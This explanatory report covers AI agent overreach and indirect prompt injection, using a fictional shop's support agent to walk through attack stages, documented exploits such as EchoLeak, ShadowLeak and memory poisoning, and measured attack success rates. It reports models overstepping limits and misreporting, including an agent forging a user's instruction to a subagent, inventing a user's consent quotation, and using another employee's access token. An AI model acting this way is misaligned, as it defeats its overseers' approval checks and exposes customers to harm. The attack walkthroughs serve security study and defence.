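Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions from its own staff in which a Claude model had taken a destructive action without adequate permission or against an explicit limit. Researchers cut each session just before that action and let several models continue for up to eight actions, with simulated tools. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of code on one machine.

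| Where the cases came from | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past coding tasks at OpenAI, final turn regenerated | Task | 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Code sessions, resumed just before a destructive action | Session | 1% to 2% |
| Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, for instructions read as granting extra permission | Completion | Under 0.01% for Mythos 5 |

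These figures can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's resumed sessions began at unusually tempting moments, so they should produce more failures than ordinary tasks. A completion is one model output, and a session can contain many. All three measurements also come mostly from the developers' own staff, who give agents broad access and long technical tasks, so the results are only a rough guide to what a shop should expect.

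### Authority delegated to a ticket

An AI support agent's job is to act on tickets. A ticket has no authority of its own, but when a staff member tells the agent to carry out the requests in one, those requests gain that person's authority.

Suppose the customer asks for a corrected delivery address, a new pan lid and a $160 refund on a faulty coffee machine, and says a manager has approved the refund. The address and the lid are straightforward, since the staff member could have asked for both directly and in effect has.

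Whether the agent should issue the refund depends on how the operator wrote the cap. If the rule is a flat $100, the agent should refuse, because the staff member can't raise the cap and so can't authorize a ticket to raise it. But many real policies have exceptions, such as "no more than $100 per customer per day without a manager's approval". Under that rule, the sentence in the ticket supplies a fact the rule depends on, instead of conflicting with the rule.

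In Guo and colleagues' formula, the set of responses that the operator's rule allows includes a $160 refund only if a manager approved it. Ranking the system prompt above the ticket doesn't help the agent decide, because the agent must know whether the ticket is accurate to follow the rule.

A manager may have typed the sentence into the ticket. The customer may have written it after a phone call, either reporting the call accurately or mistaking "I'll look into it" for a yes. A dishonest customer could also write it as an attack. The agent may see the same words under the same tool tag in every case. To tell these cases apart, it needs evidence from a source that customers can't change, such as a record of approvals that only managers can edit. Without such a record, it should ask the staff member, who can check with the manager.

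People also rarely state how much they are delegating. The ticket might ask for $90, which is under the cap, as compensation for a $60 kettle. The staff member told the agent to do what the ticket asked, but may have read only the subject line and expected an ordinary request. If the agent takes the instruction literally, a stranger can obtain anything the staff member could have ordered. If it checks every line with the staff member, they might as well handle the ticket themselves. The agent has to judge how much the staff member meant to delegate, which its ranking of sources doesn't cover.

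Anthropic measures part of this problem in an automated audit, in which one model invents scenarios, the model under test responds and a third model scores the result. One score covers "accepting unverifiable authorization", or treating a claim of permission as though someone had confirmed it. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on this than Mythos Preview. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims more readily than Opus 5, although it ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did. These two results are compatible, because an agent could always insist on a manager's approval for large refunds and still believe every customer who claimed to have it.

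Agents can also delegate to other agents, which puts more steps between an action and the person who supposedly authorised it. In one case Anthropic found, an agent started a second agent, called a subagent, to handle part of the work. The subagent cited an instruction from the first agent as approval to edit a running job, even though both had noted that the human had told them not to edit it.

When a subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent was not a person's consent, Fable 5.1 started a new subagent and gave it an instruction, written in the user's name, saying that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had said only "post". In another session, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written.

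Both incidents belong to a category that Anthropic found in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and a separate safeguard blocked the forged instruction to the subagent. But the invented quotation exposes a weakness in the approval check, which can't distinguish real consent from invented consent if it accepts the agent's own report that a user has agreed. The shop's refund tool would have the same weakness if the agent could unlock a larger payment by filling in a box marked "manager approved".

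### Following a policy in customer service

The τ-bench family of benchmarks tests how well agents apply a written policy when customers want something the policy may not allow. Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra released the original τ-bench in 2024. It gives an agent a policy for a shop or an airline, tools that can change a database, and a customer played by another model. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct result.

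An agent built on GPT-4o, one of the strongest models then available, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The researchers also ran each task several times and counted how often every run succeeded. If p is the agent's chance of completing a given task, the score for k runs is

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks

If the agent had a 61% chance of success on every shop task, it would succeed in all eight attempts on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). The actual figure was just under 25%, because the agent handled some tasks reliably and failed others most of the time. This makes repeated tests worthwhile for a shop, since they can reveal which kinds of request its agent handles unreliably before customers do.

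Scores rose quickly, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 98% of the telephone company tasks, 86% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks in a successor benchmark, τ²-bench. An agent with a 98% chance of completing each task would still complete the same task in all of eight runs only about 85% of the time.

Some of the remaining failures may reflect gaps in the policies. In November 2025, Anthropic described an airline task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbade changes to that class of ticket, and the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse. But the policy did allow cabin upgrades, so Claude Opus 4.5 offered to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure, while Anthropic considered it a legitimate solution. The policy's text doesn't establish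 whether a real airline would welcome the upgrade fee or regard the workaround as a loophole.

### Whether more capable models fill the gaps

More capable models might make these gaps less important by understanding better what people want. A competent employee with the wrong login would know not to delete live orders. Two tests that OpenAI built after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra provide some evidence for this view. In the first, agents doing office work ran into a warning or an access restriction, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. In the second, another model had just refused to approve an action, and Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did.

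OpenAI also tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where each task could be completed safely. It compared agents with and without a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval first.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
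| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, perhaps because Astra already inferred most of the policy. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so mistakes should be less common in ordinary work.

Overreach has not fallen steadily as models have become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more than GPT-5.5, and Mythos 5 overreached more than Opus 4.8. Astra overreached less than Sol overall, but the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials. OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions during training, which may explain more of Astra's improvement than a better understanding of users does.

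Agents sometimes overstep their limits without misunderstanding them. In one audit, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. Understanding its employer's wishes better would have made little difference.

Astra's low flag rate in the coding simulation should also be interpreted cautiously. The monitor relied on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but it may have had suspicions that it didn't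 write down.

The clearest evidence on unstated limits comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when the rules excluded it more explicitly.

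Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go wrong, Astra discussed the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time but still often went beyond them. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. A more explicit rule prevented nearly all the attacks, but operators can write such a rule only for cases they have thought of.

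## How text in tickets, logs and web pages takes over an agent

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider chooses the agent's goal, whereas an agent that oversteps on its own is usually still trying to do what someone asked.

### The stages of an attack

Suppose a stalker wants the home address of one of the shop's customers. The shop's second limit forbids the agent to reveal another customer's records, but its lookup tool will open any of them. The attack has five stages:

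1. **An outsider writes to a source.** The stalker opens an account and files a ticket. Below an ordinary complaint is a passage that resembles a note from the shop's delivery system, asking whoever handles the ticket to confirm the address on a different account.
2. **The agent retrieves the text.** A staff member asks the agent to clear the queue, and the harness adds the ticket to the context along with thirty others.
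3. **The text changes the next decision.** The model should request the order behind the complaint. Instead it requests the other customer's record, because text that sounds like an authorised source can acquire that source's authority.
4. **The agent acts with its own permissions.** The lookup tool accepts the call, since the agent's login is valid. The agent then includes the address in its reply to the ticket.
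5. **The final message conceals the action.** The agent tells the staff member that it has answered 31 tickets.

The stalker uses only the ticket form, and doesn't need to know when the agent will run or which model it uses. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers in this position, who can't question the victim's agent or see how it reacts. Such an attacker can build a similar agent, test messages on it, and send the victim only one of them.

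The last stage, hiding the attack from the user, often takes no effort. The agent's summary, "Answered 31 tickets", is true, and the agent would have written the same thing without the attack. Dong and colleagues point out that many interfaces show only the agent's final response or a brief summary of its actions, so a user may never see what data went into a tool call. Some agents also work on a schedule, such as checking an inbox every hour, and notify the user only if something meets a preset condition, so there may be no final message.

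### The confused deputy

In the fourth stage, the lookup tool checked the agent's login, which was valid, and returned the record without anyone having broken into the tool. This is known as the confused deputy problem, and David C compared prompt injection to it.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file in the protected folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used the permission it had been given for saving statistics to write the user's debugging output there.

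Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission, so that naming a file would give the compiler no more access to it than the user had. This is harder to apply to an agent. By the time the model requests the customer's record, its context contains the staff member's request, the ticket and thirty others, and the tool call does not show which of them prompted it. Ordinary tool permissions don't help much either. Dong and colleagues note that these permissions determine whether the agent may call a tool, but not which information it may put in the call or for what purpose.

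An outsider can also redirect an agent without making it misuse any permission. Wang and colleagues studied sellers who steer other people's assistants. The seller controlled only the text attached to its own product, which contained general directions to keep the product in focus, relate it to the user's needs and offer help with the next steps. The seller knew nothing about the user, but the assistant had legitimate access to the user's preferences and history and used them to make a personal case for the product.

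With GPT-5 as the assistant, users simulated by language models chose the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The effect on people is unknown. But a permission check would have found nothing wrong, because the assistant was allowed to see the information it used and to make the recommendation.

### The lethal trifecta

In 2025, Willison proposed a test for whether an injection could make an agent leak data. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) summarises his "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders may have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data after a single hostile message. The shop's agent meets all three conditions because it has customer records, reads tickets from strangers and can reply. Removing any one of the three would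 have stopped the stalker, and several defences work this way.

The agent's ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. A web address can contain data, so an agent that can only open pages can still send information to whoever runs the server. An agent that can write to a ticket thread or a public code repository can leave data there for an attacker to collect.

An agent can also acquire the missing part without its operator doing anything. Connectors link assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to outside services such as Gmail and Slack, and The Next Web reports that they provide all three parts by default. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Their suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which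 could. An operator may therefore be running a connector with tools it didn't have when they approved it.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that passes it can still be dangerous. The forged finance notice obtains a $160 refund without exposing anyone's records. An agent that reads tickets and can delete orders could do serious damage without access to private data or any way to send data out.

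### Demonstrations through email

The best-documented demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email worded as an ordinary business request to a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It followed the email's instructions and added an image to its answer, with sensitive data in the image's web address. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker.

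Two other safeguards should have prevented this. One removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere. The employee didn't click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the problem came from.

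An attacker could have reached any email or file that Copilot could read for that employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no use against customers, and only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. The subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but "real-world" there refers to the product.

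A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. ShadowLeak hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring the user's computer could not have seen it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

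### Demonstrations through tickets, code and logs

A 2025 demonstration by the security company General Analysis closely resembles the shop's situation. The researchers set up a fictional support system on Supabase, a database service with a connector that lets coding assistants run database commands. Support staff could not read a table of secret access tokens. An attacker filed a ticket containing instructions, and a developer later asked a coding assistant, Cursor, to show the latest tickets. Cursor, whose database login bypassed the restrictions on support staff, read the table and posted its contents as a new message on the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

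One connector had supplied the whole trifecta. In response, Supabase recommended read-only access and added text around query results to discourage the model from following instructions in them. Read-only access would have stopped this attack by preventing the assistant from posting the message. The added text is an instructed limit, so it works only if the model follows it.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub, where developers store code and discuss it in threads called issues, which anyone can open on a public project. In the demonstration, a user connected Claude to GitHub with a login that covered public and private projects, then asked it to look at the issues on a public one. A hostile issue led the agent to read the private projects and publish personal details from them, including the user's salary, in a proposed change to the public project. Invariant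 argued that GitHub could not fix this alone by patching its servers. It suggested, among other measures, limiting an agent to one project per session to keep public issues and private code out of the same context.

In September 2025, the security company Tenable published an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to people who run software on Google's cloud. The researchers sent a web request with instructions in the field that names the visitor's browser, and the logging system recorded it. When an engineer asked for an explanation of the entry, Gemini followed the instructions and added a link to a fake login page. Tenable also described how an attacker might use Gemini's access to gather information about a company's cloud systems. Google stopped showing clickable links in the explanations.

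The engineer still had to click that link, so this attack was less automatic than EchoLeak. The shop's agent is more exposed because it can run commands on the servers whose logs it reads.

### The attacks of July and August 2026

The Next Web's article covered four pieces of security research published over about ten days in July 2026. Only one used injected text. Another, PromptArmor's survey of connectors, involved no attack.

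In the third case, Manifold Security found that any extension installed in a user's browser could start one of nine preset tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, by faking a mouse click. The tasks included reading the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This is a confused deputy, but the fault is in ordinary software that failed to check whether a person had clicked. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic restricted outside extensions to the preset tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, but had not fixed the faked-click flaw by 14 July. By default, the user still has to approve the task, but choosing "Act without asking" removes that step.

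In the fourth attack, researchers at the security company Semgrep used ten tainted training examples to make an open-weight model write code with a hidden security flaw. This took about an hour and cost less than £75. Separating trusted from untrusted text would not help against this attack, because the hostile behaviour is already in the model.

The injection attack used a single email to plant a false memory in a personal assistant. The researchers sent the email to an inbox they had connected to the assistant. It passed the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the assistant saved the attacker's instructions without telling the user.

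In August, Zenity Labs showed at the Black Hat security conference how ordinary content could take over five AI browsers: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. Notebookcheck reported that the attack could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and that the victim did not have to click. The browser assistant acts with the user's identity and connected accounts, and according to CTech, the results ranged from stolen data to control of the whole computer. An AI browser has all three parts of the trifecta almost by definition, because it reads unfamiliar pages while logged in as the user.

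### Injected text that outlasts the session

An attacker ordinarily has to get the injected text into the agent's context for each attack, but has to do so only once if the agent copies the text into its memory.

Suppose a ticket leads the shop's agent to save a note that a customer is a wholesale buyer, exempt from the refund cap. A month later, the customer asks for a $400 refund. The agent reads its own note and pays. The ticket that planted the exemption is no longer in the context, and a filter that checked the new request would find nothing suspicious.

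Zhang and colleagues counted such an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false information, its visible response didn't reveal this, and the information affected a later session. In each test, they sent harmless emails and one hostile email through a real mail server, then started a new session with a question designed to make the agent use the false memory. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

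Agents such as OpenClaw keep their memory in ordinary text files that they can edit. One file holds facts about the user, another the agent's standing instructions, and another the tasks it carries out on a schedule. The harm from a false entry depends on which file it is in. A false fact may distort an answer, but a false task could lead the agent to act repeatedly with no user present.

Configuration files can be even more dangerous, because they may control the limits that software enforces. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, edit a settings file to turn off a software-enforced limit, the requirement that it get approval before running commands. Microsoft released a fix that August.

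Businesses already try to plant text in assistants' memories. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 distinct examples of this, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft named the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The companies wanted favourable recommendations rather than passwords. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many assistants saved the text.

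### What researchers have found on the open web

The demonstrations show what an attacker could do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for prompt injections that people had actually published. They searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

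A search for 3,963 phrases typical of injections found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, some of them in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. Searches of two other databases, which catalogue computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

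The table shows the aims that the researchers inferred. An injection can have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its instructions, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
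| Promote a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Most of these look like website owners trying to keep AI systems away or interfere with them. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material that other people posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. Attacks like the one on the shop, in which a stranger writes on someone else's page, are therefore a minority on the open web. They may be more common in tickets and private inboxes, which Common Crawl doesn't cover.

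People viewing the pages would have missed about 87% of the injections. Around half were in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. An agent that receives only the text of a page wouldn't see those either, so the total overstates what agents read. The total is also too low in other ways, because the search could find only known phrases and would have missed sites that show an injection only to AI agents. The injections tend to last, as 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

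Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026, using Gemini and then human reviewers to sort the matches. Google also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. One site directed agents to a page that never finishes loading. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and none of the more advanced methods from published research appeared in significant numbers. The number of malicious matches grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base.

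Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more hostile aims in its own monitoring data than Google did. Attempts to make an AI produce irrelevant output were the most common, at 28.6% of cases, but 14.2% were attempts to destroy data. One pair of sites was designed to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve a scam. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more malicious sites than a general archive does, which may explain much of the difference.

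### Criminal use and effects on real agents

None of these three surveys identified a deployed agent that had obeyed one of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, and the models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs. The models had no tools, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would have acted on the text. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an injection like the one on the glasses page fooling a working advertisement checker.

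Two campaigns from July 2026 are more clearly criminal. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as documentation for a Python package (code that other programmers can reuse). The site's creator filled the page with keywords so that an agent looking for help with the package would be likely to find it. Hidden text presented paying a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error, and gave ways to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The site also demanded the fee from human visitors. The creator's GitHub account linked to nine similar sites, including a running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had already reported for trying to make agents buy its shoes.

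Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake site when the researchers also supplied the real one. When they didn't, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

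The websites were real, but the only agents known to have fallen for them were Zscaler's own, so Zscaler overstates the results when it calls them "measurable real-world impact". SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the criminal's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, though not for the small amount the site requested. There could still be victims, since the site also took cards. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price might be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people set for agents. If so, victims might not notice the loss.

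The clearest case of damage through a real agent came from a GitHub issue. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a weakness in the public project for Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort incoming issues, and text in an issue's title could take over that agent. After several more steps, an attacker could obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later, someone published an unauthorised version, which developers downloaded roughly 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the attack and used it against Cline. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, but the same credentials would have let the attacker install anything on those developers' computers.

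## How often such attacks succeed, and what the figures mean

Researchers measure how often indirect prompt injection works by attacking agents in simulated settings and recording the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Known incidents can't provide this rate, because a victim may never notice a successful attack and nobody counts the failed ones. Published rates for recent models range from 0% to more than 90%, and Claude Opus 5 has scored at both ends. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, such as how skilled the attackers were, how many tries they had and what counted as a success.

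### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government AI institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

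Each of the 41 scenarios started with the agent partway through a task, and the harmful action always resembled what the agent was already doing. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote part of a marketing email in the inbox, trying to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In other scenarios, the participant controlled a code comment, a product review or an advertisement on a web page.

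Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Gemini failed at least once in each of the remaining 37 scenarios, and about 12,000 attempts broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Attacks had the highest success rate, 4.82%, against agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, as the shop's agent does. The rate was 3.13% for agents that worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents. Text that imitated the agent's own reasoning had the highest average success rate of the 27 attack strategies the researchers identified, at 4.3%. This result fits Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion, although the next two strategies were close behind at 4.1% and 4.0%.

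More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a science test was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half Gemini's rate. How the developer trained a model appeared to matter more than how capable it was.

### What counted as a success

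In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always whether the answer concealed the injection and the harmful action from the user. The researchers required this because users tend to see only the final answer.

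Concealment makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also passed in about 53% of those:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%

For Opus 4.5, the share that also passed was 23.7%. Dividing the attacks' 0.5% success rate by that share suggests the model took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published figure. An operator may care more about the higher number, because if the shop's agent sends a customer's address to a stalker, telling the staff member afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

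The researchers' method of counting attempts also lowered the rates. Participants could try an attack, see how the agent responded, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded. The overall rate of 3.2% includes the attempts they didn't submit, so it depends partly on how much people experimented before submitting.

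In other respects, the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and which tools the agent had used so far. They also knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, including details such as the identifier of the email to hide. The shop's stalker would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

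The bound is loose because a criminal who expects to steal a large sum could spend more on an attack than a share of $40,000 would justify. Participants also showed no sign of running out of ideas, since the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end.

### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of runs on the other models, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5.

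An attacker who doesn't know which model the shop uses could therefore prepare an attack on the most robust model available and expect it to have a good chance of working on the others. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who prepares. An attacker with a close enough copy of the shop's agent, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, can fail hundreds of times in private and send the shop only a message that has already worked on the copy. That message's chance of success might be nearer to 50% than to 0.5%.

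### Attack rates in system cards

The competition's models are now old, and the main source for newer ones is the system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards give separate attack success rates for different kinds of work, and the rates differ widely. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reported no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

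Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 covers agents that use a web browser. Professional attackers wrote injections for 129 simulated environments, and each model faced ten attempts in each environment. "Auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, checks both the text an agent reads and the actions it proposes. These results are for models with extended thinking, which write out their reasoning before they act.

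| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one success in 1,290 attempts. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic tested, always runs at least some safeguards, so the left-hand figures describe the models rather than anything a customer would use. They are still useful to a company that builds its own agent on one of these models without Anthropic's safeguards.

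A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported the best score yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but nearly a third of attacks in a browser test succeeded against the same model. Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It raised attackers' success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test, but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in a coding test.

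The Gray Swan benchmark grew out of the public competition and uses attacks that worked on several models. The July version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6.

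Gray Swan later enlarged the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, attacks on the model succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The model was weakest in graphical interfaces, where the success rate with 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Almost every model in the public competition had been weakest in tool use.

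Developers have reported further progress since then. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, on 9 November.

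### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A customer can file more than one ticket, so the shop needs to know how the risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

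1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1%, the chance is about 1.5% after 15 attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

Measured rates usually rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the rate after ten would be

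1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%

The table compares the formula with the measured rates for this model and three from the July benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

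The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine that Opus 4.5 was completely safe in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. The average for one attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts, it would be

0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%

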